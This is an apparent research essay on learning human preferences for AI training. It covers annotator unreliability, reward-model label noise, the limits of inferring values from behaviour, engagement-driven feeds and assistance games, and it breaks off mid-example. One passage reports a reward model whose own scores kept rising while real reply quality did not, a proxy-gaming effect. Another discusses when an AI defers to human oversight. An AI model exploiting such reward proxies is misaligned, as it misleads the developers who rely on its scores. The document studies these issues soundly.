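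The annotators failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 annotators reported none. One annotator had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the other reply instead, the annotator praised it for accurately stating that Lucifer is the brightest object after the moon and the sun.

The experiment shows how poorly people monitor their choices and reasons afterwards, which matters most to developers who train models on written explanations. It doesn't show that 91% of the labels in a training set are wrong, because annotators had already made their choices when the swap took place, and an ordinary annotation platform would have recorded them correctly.

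The justifications also suggest that many people remembered more than the headline figure implies. In 69 cases (34.5%), the justification mentioned content from the reply the person had originally chosen. These people may not have read the new page carefully. Only 42 justifications (21%) clearly drew on the swapped reply, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match to either reply.

Asking people to choose again tests the labels more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. Where they had originally found one reply only slightly better, they preferred it again 59% of the time. If each person has a fixed preference and misreports it at random with probability e, the two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 68% then implies an error rate of 20%, and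 59% implies about 29%. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, and some may have changed their minds, but these rates are high enough that their effect on a reward model is worth examining.

### How much do wrong labels matter?

Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average difference in score between preferred and rejected replies, and reversing 33% did the same for the larger model. The usual measure, accuracy, is how often a model gives the preferred reply the higher score, and it changed little. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

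The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this pattern. If a share s of labels is reversed at random, a reply that won with probability P now wins with probability

½ + (1 − 2s)(P − ½).

When s is 16.3%, a reply that won 90% of comparisons wins 77%, and its lead in score falls from 2.2 to 1.2. The reply stays ahead as long as s is below 50%, and the accuracy test depends only on which reply is ahead. Developers could partly compensate for the smaller leads by increasing β. If the errors are random and there are enough data, a halved reward signal is therefore less serious than it sounds.

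Errors that follow a pattern can be more harmful than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two replies were closest in score, the signal almost disappeared. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it largely intact. People's judgements are also least stable on close comparisons, but this test exaggerates the danger, because an annotator who answers those comparisons at random gets only about half of them wrong.

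Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. When a reward model was trained with half the labels reversed, the replies it picked scored no higher than random ones on a model trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the replies were improving.

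### Can values be separated from errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without further assumptions, a developer can't solve these problems by observing people to find out which of their answers are mistakes. They describe a person using two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person values, and the planner p turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out R.

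Any values R are compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that connects them, such as one that ignores the values and always produces that behaviour. Suppose Ron asks for drug B although it is useless against his pneumonia. He may want to recover and be misinformed about the drug, want to stay ill and know exactly what it does, or have no preference and ask for B out of habit. Telling him that drug A works and seeing whether he switches would not settle which explanation is right, because the theorem covers his behaviour in every possible situation, including that one. Even if he switches, a strange enough planner makes this consistent with wanting to stay ill.

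The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes R and p together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
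- The person values doing the opposite, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three explanations need almost nothing more. A sensible explanation probably requires a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, but this is a conjecture. There is a firmer argument that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and the planner reverses everything, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

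People interpret each other successfully all the time, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes others tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine would need some too.

### The same problem with answers

Giving an answer is a kind of behaviour, so the result also applies to statements. In the medical advice example, the answers show only that the true difference in value and the bias from the wording add up to 0.5. The true difference could be 0.5 with no bias, or −0.5 with a bias of 1.0. A reward model gives a single estimate only because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the bias is zero.

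Changing the wording shows how much the biases of two wordings differ, but not how large each bias is. If 62% of people choose A under one wording and 38% under another, the two biases must differ by 1.0. But the true difference could still be 0.5, −0.5 or something else, depending on which wording is more misleading. Similarly, the average ratings of the reactor requests, 79.6 and 64.7, don't show which is closer to what people would think after reflection.

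Asking people which of their answers were mistakes produces more answers that need interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Such reports can still be useful if we add a reasonable assumption that doesn't come from the answers themselves, for example that people usually know when they are in pain and have no reason to lie about it.

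### What later research adds

Later research mostly replaces the general problem with narrower ones in which the errors have a known form. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a method by Gong and Zhang that infers both what people want and what they wrongly believe about the effects of their actions. This method would suit Ron's case if his mistake is a false belief. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's way of deciding stays the same, and studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning.

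In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose a study technique works 40% of the time, but the user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. To her, it seems to work 55% of the time (0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60). She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose technique works 55% of the time, so an assistant that sees only her choices cannot tell the two users apart, however long it watches. The proof assumes the assistant doesn't know how often the technique really works.

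The assistant can learn more by intervening. Biechy and colleagues consider a user whose confirmation bias makes her more likely to overlook a technique's failures the more she believes in it. If the assistant makes the technique fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will probably give it up, while a biased user who is confident enough will probably continue. They prove that, under their assumptions, a limited number of forced failures can distinguish the two with any desired accuracy. They also describe a gentler version that never overrides the user's choices.

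The method doesn't work for every bias. If a user overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure, she reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user would. The assistant has to know something about the kind of error before it can design a test that reveals it.

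## Do choices teach a machine more than statements?

Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers choices as well as statements, so a machine that learns from either needs some assumption about people's mistakes. One source may still be more informative than the other. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* by having people prepare an AI agent to choose lotteries for them.

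### Instructions or past choices

The 267 participants, all US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could still see their earlier choices as they wrote. Their bonus could come from a lottery the agent picked by following these instructions, so they had good reason to make them useful. Later they made their own choices in 13 new pairs.

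For each participant, Ellis and Huang gave one agent only the earlier choices and another only the instructions. Both agents used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the 13 new choices. The researchers also tested an agent with no information about the participant, and one with instructions Claude had written based on the participant's earlier choices.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
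|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is statistically significant but small. Out of 13 choices, the agent with no information about the person got about 8.5 right on average, the one with the person's instructions 9.2, and the one with past choices 9.6. A standard expected utility model fitted to each person's earlier choices predicted 75% of the new ones, so the language model didn't extract anything unusual from the choices.

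Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the difficult pairs or the pairs that test for the Allais pattern. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%, probably because most people choose the same way on easy pairs.

### Why the instructions fell short

Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices, so text can carry most of the useful information. Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap largely reflects people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. Effort may matter too, since Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the participants' averaged 239. Claude's text is also a summary of past choices, so it doesn't show that people could have reported the same things by looking inward. Not every AI writes useful summaries. When GPT-5.4 both wrote and followed the instructions, it predicted 71% of choices, no better than with the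 participants' own words.

The advantage of choices over instructions grew as people departed more from expected utility theory. The two agents did about equally well for people whose choices showed no departures in four comparisons. Each departure lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the agent with choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who fit the theory only have to describe their attitude to different amounts of money, while others must also explain how they treat probabilities. Random choices can also look like departures, in two of the four comparisons on average, but they don't explain why the gap widened, because they should hurt the agent that learned from them at least as much as the other one.

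Participants also picked which of the two agents would choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from guessing. If everyone had picked the agent given their past choices, about 62% would have been right.

### Later choices as the standard

Suppose a participant called Felix writes "always take the higher average payout" but takes a guaranteed $20 whenever he can get it. He does the same in the new pairs. The agent given his choices predicts this, but the agent given his instructions doesn't. If Felix likes certainty and forgot to mention it, the first agent represents his preferences more accurately. But if he regards those choices as lapses and wrote the instruction to prevent them, the second agent would serve him better, even though its predictions would be scored as wrong.

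Using later choices as the standard favours choice data, because it tests how well each source captures the disposition behind a person's choices, which may differ from the person's informed preference. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that evaluation is harder when statements and choices diverge, for example because people overweight the present or want to make a good impression. The easy pairs are less open to this objection, because in each, one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average. The agent with choices predicted 99% of these correctly, and the agent with instructions 95%.

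The new pairs also closely resembled the old ones. Two were old pairs with prizes ten times as large, and several others were slight variations. Past choices are most useful when the new choices are this similar, while instructions can cover situations that haven't come up yet.

That matters for decisions unlike small lotteries. Participants earned $12 on average, and their choices couldn't show how they feel about dying. Esther could tell an agent in one sentence that she won't accept any risk of death for better health, but the agent couldn't prove this from any number of her refusals.

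### Choices between chatbot replies

A few choices between lotteries can reveal a lot about a person's preferences because lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities, while chatbot replies differ in length, tone, accuracy, layout and much else. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the PRISM dataset to compare what 1,396 people said they wanted from an AI with how they rated 29,347 replies.

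Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. People who gave a quality higher priority favoured replies from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. A person who asks for "informative" answers may therefore be reporting a real preference that a program misses because it measures informativeness badly.

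Concrete requests were more useful, since participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. But participants' ratings didn't reveal much about them as individuals either. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate each person's weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11 points.

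### When people can't stop

Choices can also mislead a machine that has plenty of them to learn from. Suppose a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of online platforms.

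In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. Take Sam, who is watching short videos. While his considered self wants to watch, each video is worth v to him on average, and it costs him W, the value of whatever else he could be doing. After each video, his considered self wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, the video also triggers an impulse to watch another, and Sam continues whether he wants to or not. On average, if he opens the app at all,

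videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the time when Sam wants to watch, and the second covers the time when he just can't stop. The table below shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
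| Harder to stop watching | 0.900 | 0.800 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.900 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that records only how long Sam stays can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, his viewing time rises until he gets nothing out of it, and then he stops opening the app. This happens even though the platform's only goal in the model is to make its users happy, because it treats time spent as a measure of benefit.

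Kleinberg and colleagues accept that viewing time and benefit can rise together, up to a point, if more gripping videos are also more valuable. Their decision to treat the considered self's wishes as Sam's actual preferences is more debatable. It is close to Harsanyi's idea of informed preferences, but it gives no weight to any pleasure Sam takes in the extra videos.

### Engagement and stated wishes on social media

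Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for a conflict between what 806 American Twitter users engaged with and what they said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. For each tweet, users then said whether they wanted to see others like it.

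Users wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets users said they wanted, though not a bad guide to what they wanted overall.

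Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that showed each user the ten tweets they said they wanted most, out of the roughly 20 in the survey. It contained less anger and political hostility than the algorithm's feed, but the hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. Users may sincerely want such a feed, but they might change their minds if they knew more about what it left out. They also had little to choose from, since the survey may not have included many civil tweets from the other side.

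Some kinds of engagement match people's stated wishes better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in posts. On average, users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted.

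Reposts matched stated values best, with a correlation of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. Likes came next, at 0.25 and 0.22. Replies showed almost no relationship, at −0.07 and 0.06. The analysis of users' own engagement covers 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. People may reply to a post because they object to it, though Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly. An algorithm that learned from such replies would show people more of what they argue with. According to code Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like.

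Following an account and reposting are choices too. The results therefore support deliberate choices over reactions more than they support statements over choices.

Both Twitter studies use people's statements to judge their behaviour, and Ellis and Huang use behaviour to judge instructions, so each design favours the source it takes as its standard. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments outside both designs, in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This suggests that the time people spend on social media overstates how much they benefit from it, though it doesn't show that any particular survey answer is correct.

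### A language model chooses between lives

Developers could also try to learn preferences from what people have written. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed a sample of Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied at random in income, age at death, hardship at work and other features. The researchers then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, at the time OpenAI's most advanced model, and told it to answer as an adult American. They did this before publishing the survey results, so the model couldn't have learned those results from its training text.

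Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. People who saw a pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time.

GPT-5.4 matches a person's answers better than another person does, partly because it is more consistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues used the repeated pairs to estimate that people answer as if at random 30% of the time. Without this randomness, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in each pair. If GPT-5.4 always followed that majority, its immediate answers would correlate at 0.38 with individual people's answers. The actual correlation was 0.33, from which the researchers estimate that the model correctly infers the majority preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% when it reasons first. Both estimates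 are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

GPT-5.4 was less reliable on how much income a longer life is worth. The value implied by its answers was 44% above the human one when it answered immediately and 126% above when it reasoned first. Six other OpenAI models gave values between 72% below and 42% above. For avoiding hardship at work, GPT-5.4's value was 32% too low when it answered immediately and 75% too high when it reasoned. Reasoning helped it predict which life people would pick, but didn't help it estimate the trade-offs they would make. A government that used such figures to decide how much to spend on extending lives would get very different answers from different models.

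GPT-5.4 also recovered the preferences of a group rather than of individuals. Its predictions did not meaningfully improve when it was given a respondent's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as risk and work.

### What agreement with people shows

The human answers in this study are themselves stated preferences, because nobody had to live either life. Luttmer (2024), in *Living Large or Long?*, calls them "hypothetical choices" and proposes tests of whether they measure underlying preferences. GPT-5.4's agreement with these answers shows that it can predict how Americans answer this kind of question, but not that the people or the model would choose the life an informed person would want.

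The agreement arguably shows somewhat more. The model learned from memoirs, obituaries and online discussions of regret, and many of the writers had lived with the results of their decisions. If their writing and the survey responses indicate the same preferences, each lends the other some support.

But writers and respondents can make the same mistakes. Healthy people who imagine only the losses of life in a wheelchair also write novels and newspaper articles, and a model trained on these may repeat their judgement. A vivid detail could also have swayed both GPT-5.4 and the respondents, since they read the same stories. People tended to choose the story they saw first, while GPT-5.4's immediate answers favoured the second about five times as strongly, so a shared preference for the first story can't explain the agreement. Other shared biases could. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't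 yet be certain whether such models recover preferences or reproduce biases, and suggest testing the models on decisions where researchers know the right answer.

### Which source suits which decision

No experiment compares choices and statements across every kind of decision. The table below is a judgement, based on separate studies, of which source is more likely to be right. It separates what a person will do from what she would want if she were informed.

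| Decision | What the person will do | What she would want if informed |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch, or a painkiller for a recurring headache | Past choices | Usually past choices |
| Social media and other temptations | Past choices | Considered statements and deliberate choices, such as whom to follow |
| Joining a pension plan or choosing a hospital | Past choices, if the default and the available information stay the same | Statements from people who understand the options |
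| Accepting a vaccine or screening test | Past choices, where they exist; surveys have a mixed record | Whichever the person made with better information |
| Major surgery or care near death | Recent statements, together with what similar patients have chosen | Statements made after the patient understands the options |
| A principle, such as refusing every risk of death | The stated principle, checked against conduct | The stated principle, if she keeps it after seeing what it costs |
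| Deciding which patient gets a kidney | Past choices | Neither source alone |

Choices are the strongest evidence of preferences when decisions are frequent and have quick results. Such decisions also give an observer many examples to learn from. Temptation can make people's choices differ from what they say they want. Sam's viewing history predicts how long he will watch tonight, but his remark that he wants to stop after ten videos may better describe what he wants.

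A patient facing a major operation has made few comparable choices before, so a machine has to rely on what she says or on what other patients did. It can learn from other patients' choices how people respond to pain and fear, which healthy people predict badly, but it can't learn from them whether this patient has a religious objection that most of the others lacked.

When people choose who should receive a kidney, the features they rely on may differ from those they think should count. A machine that learned from their choices would reproduce any weight they gave to a patient's past drinking, even if they believe it shouldn't count. If the machine learned only from their stated principles, it might decide cases in ways they would reject when they saw the patients involved.

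Neither choices nor statements directly measure what is good for a person. Surveys of how people feel after a decision give some evidence, but the answers are also statements. Freud's refusal of painkillers also shows that a person may care about more than how he feels.

Whether a machine should learn from choices or statements depends on what it is for. If a hospital wants to know how many patients will need treatment, the choices of earlier patients are probably the best guide, and they suggest that the woman who said at sixty that she would refuse chemotherapy may well accept it. Her doctor may instead want to know whether accepting would be a mistake, and those choices don't show that. Her statement at least gives him a reason to ask her what has changed.

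## How can learning from reports be made more reliable?

Some proposals for learning from reports try to describe the errors in people's answers. Others change the question or limit what a machine may do with the answer.

### Describing the error

The prospect theory correction of standard gambles is one error model, but computer scientists began with a simpler one. *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, a 2004 paper by Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen, described two algorithms for learning a person's utilities from inconsistent decisions. An entry on the forum LessWrong credits them as the first to do so. They treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. If the deviations are random, observing more choices reduces their effect. But a man who smokes every day and wishes he didn't makes the same mistake each time,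 so this method would count smoking as something he wants.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models two systematic errors, false beliefs and impatience. In the model, an impatient person gives a reward d steps away only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the impatience. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would probably have gone to the closer branch.

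Suppose k is 1, the closer branch is two steps from her starting point, and the café is five. The second branch is on her route, two steps before the café. Let a donut be worth D and the café C. She sets off for the café, so C/6 must be greater than D/3, which means C is more than 2D. She gives in at the second branch, so D must be greater than C/3, which means C is less than 3D. On these assumptions, the café is worth between two and three times as much to her as the donut she ate. A model that leaves out impatience would have to treat her route as a random slip.

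Evans and colleagues compared such inferences with human judgement. They showed 50 people a character who ate donuts on two trips out of three and on the other took a detour that avoided the donut shop. Their model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. They report a margin of seven points, which is about one standard error for 50 people, so the usual 95% interval would run from about 40% to 68%. Both ranges include an even split. The result also shows only what onlookers infer, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard.

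The same behaviour can have several plausible explanations. When people knew nothing about Alice's habits, they explained her route by temptation less often than by a false belief or a simple preference for the second branch. A program's answer therefore depends on the probability its designers assign to each explanation before giving it any behavioural data.

### Newer error models

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to chatbot training. Its method adjusts β, a number that multiplies the difference between two replies' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The lower β is, the less an annotator's answer affects the reward model. Some earlier methods lowered β for every answer to a difficult question. The new method lowers it for individual answers that seem biased, so annotators who resist the bias keep their influence.

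In the earlier example about medical advice, reply B was better by 0.5 points, but the wording of the instructions led 62% of annotators to choose A. If a developer uses a β of 0.42 for answers that favour A and leaves it at 1 for the others, the fitted difference returns to about −0.5, the true value. With a β of 0.8 for answers that favour A, the difference is +0.3, so the worse reply still scores higher. With 0.2, it is −1.5, three times too large. The developer has to know how large the bias is to choose the right β, and can't learn that from the answers.

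Other recent methods model different errors. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from people's actions how their attention is biased, though their large test used artificial drivers in recorded traffic scenes. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) infer a person's attitude to risk. They prove that many utility functions can fit the same behaviour, and that watching the person in several environments narrows the possibilities. But they assume that the person's goal is already known and that she maximises expected utility, so their model doesn't fit Esther, who refuses every risk of death.

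Even a long list of known biases may leave out an important one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests replacing the list with resource rationality, the principle that many apparent errors come from sensible ways of saving time and mental effort. A program that uses this principle can allow for biases nobody has catalogued, and can give more weight to decisions a person thought about for longer. The paper suggests this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, because it adds an assumption about where mistakes come from. But an annotator who picks the reply she thinks her employer wants isn't saving effort, so the program could still infer her preferences wrongly.

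### Asking for reasons as well as choices

Asking someone why she installed solar panels can help to show whether she cares about the climate, her electricity bill or both. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems*, tested this idea with a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points between six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Annotators labelled the values in these explanations, and the analysis uses the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

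The program ranks a person's values from her choices alone by adding up, for each value, the points she gave to the policies it is relevant to. Suppose Femke gives 60 points to letting the municipality take the lead and 40 to large-scale generation at a few sites. The program treats all five values as relevant to the first policy, but only cost and nature as relevant to the second. Cost and nature therefore get 100 points each, and the other three values get 60 each.

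Femke explains her first choice only by saying that someone has to take charge. The program then stops counting that policy towards cost and nature, which fall to 40, and uses her explanation to place leadership above the two values it was tied with. This rule is crude, because if she explains her second choice by saying she wants to protect the landscape, cooperation and self-determination still rank above nature, although she never mentioned either.

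Two evaluators read some participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (45%). Where they agreed, the method that combined choices and explanations matched their judgements 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone.

The design of the comparison also favours methods that use explanations. Liscio and colleagues treated cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so the choice-only method ranked it first or joint first for every participant, whatever they chose. The evaluators had read the explanations too, so it isn't surprising that they agreed more with methods that used them. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The method that used only explanations did almost as well as the combined one, so the study supports collecting reasons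 but provides little evidence on how to combine them with choices.

Liscio and colleagues also designed a way to decide whom to question further. Their program picks the people whose choices imply a ranking most different from the one their explanations imply, and asks them whether it has interpreted their explanations correctly. In the test, which simulated the replies with existing labels, this strategy was no better than picking people at random. It tended to select people who had written few explanations, because a ranking based on one or two remarks consists mostly of ties and so differs greatly from a ranking based on 100 points.

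In a real consultation, people might not only confirm what they had meant but also change a choice after seeing that it conflicted with their reasons, which the simulation couldn't test. But stated reasons are also reports, and may be inaccurate. In the kidney study, the most consistent participants said they had relied on more features than their choices suggested. If Femke gave whichever reason sounded most public-spirited, prioritizing it would move the program further from what drove her choice.

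### Letting people decline to compare

A questionnaire could offer two more answers, "I can't compare these" and "I would never accept this". Neither fits on an ordinary utility scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several ways to store them, including a range of utilities, a separate score for each value, and a limit that the rest of the calculation must stay within.

Suppose Clara and Esther have the same painful illness. Clara's answers again put u, the utility to her of living with it, anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95, and Esther still refuses every treatment that might kill her.

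| Option | Possible results | Value to Clara | Esther's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Illness continues | u | Allowed |
| Drug | 60% cure, 40% no change | 0.6 + 0.4u | Allowed |
| Safer operation | 97% cure, 3% death | 0.97 | Ruled out |
| Riskier operation | 88% cure, 12% death | 0.88 | Ruled out |

For Clara, the drug is better than both no treatment and the riskier operation at every value of u in her range, but it is better than the safer operation only if u is above 0.925. A machine that stores the range can rule out the first two options and leave her to choose between the drug and the safer operation. It has to compare the options at each value of u. If it compared only their ranges, it would miss that the drug is always better than no treatment, because the drug's range of 0.92 to 0.98 overlaps with the no-treatment range of 0.80 to 0.95.

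The limit rules out both operations for Esther. She prefers health to illness and the drug can't make her health worse, so the machine recommends the drug.

The machine would give worse advice if it used single numbers. The midpoint of Clara's range is 0.875, which makes the drug worth 0.95 and the safer operation 0.97. The machine would recommend the operation without telling her that the choice was close. Esther's standard gamble score is 1, so the machine would value a harmless drug that would probably cure her at 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as no treatment.

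*Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) describes a similar approach. A program starts with an incomplete model of a person's utilities, rules out plans it can prove are inferior, and asks for more information in stages. This saves people from answering questions that couldn't affect the decision.

These formats let people express more kinds of preference but don't correct mistaken answers. Clara may say she can't compare two lives because thinking about them is unpleasant, and an annotator paid for each comparison may give the same answer to finish sooner. Esther may have misunderstood the odds. The machine also needs information about what her limit covers, because a ban on every risk of death would stop her from travelling to the pharmacy.

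Combining many people's answers is also harder. Liscio and colleagues recognised that some people can't rank all their values, but still gave everyone a complete ranking because incomplete ones are difficult to combine fairly. If the drug didn't exist and a health service could pay for only one operation, the stored answers wouldn't settle whether Clara's wish for it should outweigh Esther's refusal.

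### Asking about values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing for a machine to learn. A preference doesn't include the person's reasons, so it gives little guidance about options she hasn't seen. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person judges the options by separate values, such as honesty and health, weighs these values against each other as far as she can, and then acts. They also want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standards for a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate those standards.

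Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a way to collect values from 500 people chosen to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. An interviewer based on the language model GPT-4 then asked participants what they would pay attention to when responding, and whether they valued those things for their own sake or only as a means to something else.

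The interviewer summarised the answers on a "values card", which participants could edit. Someone who started with a slogan about abortion might end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants produced a card.

GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. When most said yes, Klingefjord and colleagues linked the two values, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other values that rank highly.

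Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. People whose first answers were strongly ideological were as likely as others to say the values expressed what they cared about. "Informed autonomy", the most common value among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the process can find expertise without choosing experts in advance, though it is a single example.

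The researchers also tested whether cards written for one request applied to others. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards written for their own request and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. But if a card about a child's homework seems equally suitable for a question about abortion, it may be too general to guide a reply to either.

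These results are also reports. Participants said that a card expressed their values, but nobody checked whether they acted on those values or would produce the same card a month later. GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, under instructions to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Wu's annotators readily defended chatbot replies they hadn't chosen, so approving a well-written card is weak evidence that someone held the value before the interview. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants the same story in reverse. If most people in each group thought the change made the person wiser, the link between the two values would reflect how the stories were written.

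A card can still be a better basis for training than an unexplained choice between two replies, because people can read it and object to it. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer a chatbot trained that way.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

A machine could also allow for its remaining errors by staying uncertain about what a person wants and asking before it does anything irreversible. Researchers study this in assistance games, in which a person and a machine work towards the person's goal but only the person knows what it is. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites AssistanceZero, a system that gave effective help in the computer game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals.

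Suppose an assistant that manages a patient's care can book an operation at once or ask her first. It calculates an 80% chance that she wants the operation, which would then be worth 10 points to her, and a 20% chance that she doesn't, in which case it would cost her 30. Booking it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average. If the assistant asks and she always answers correctly, the average is 8, because it never books an unwanted operation. If she answers wrongly with probability e, the average is

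0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e.

Asking is therefore better as long as she is wrong less than 43% of the time. The assistant has a reason to ask even if she makes many mistakes, but it needs a roughly correct estimate of how often she makes them and in which direction. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies a related problem with two machines and derives what one of them has to believe about human rationality before it will defer.

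The method fails if the assistant's model of human error leaves out the true explanation. Suppose its designers allow for only two reasons why Esther might refuse an operation, and the assistant starts by treating them as equally likely. One is that her pain is mild, in which case she would still accept a very safe operation nine times out of ten. The other is that her pain is severe, but irrational fear makes her refuse nine times out of ten, however safe the operation is.

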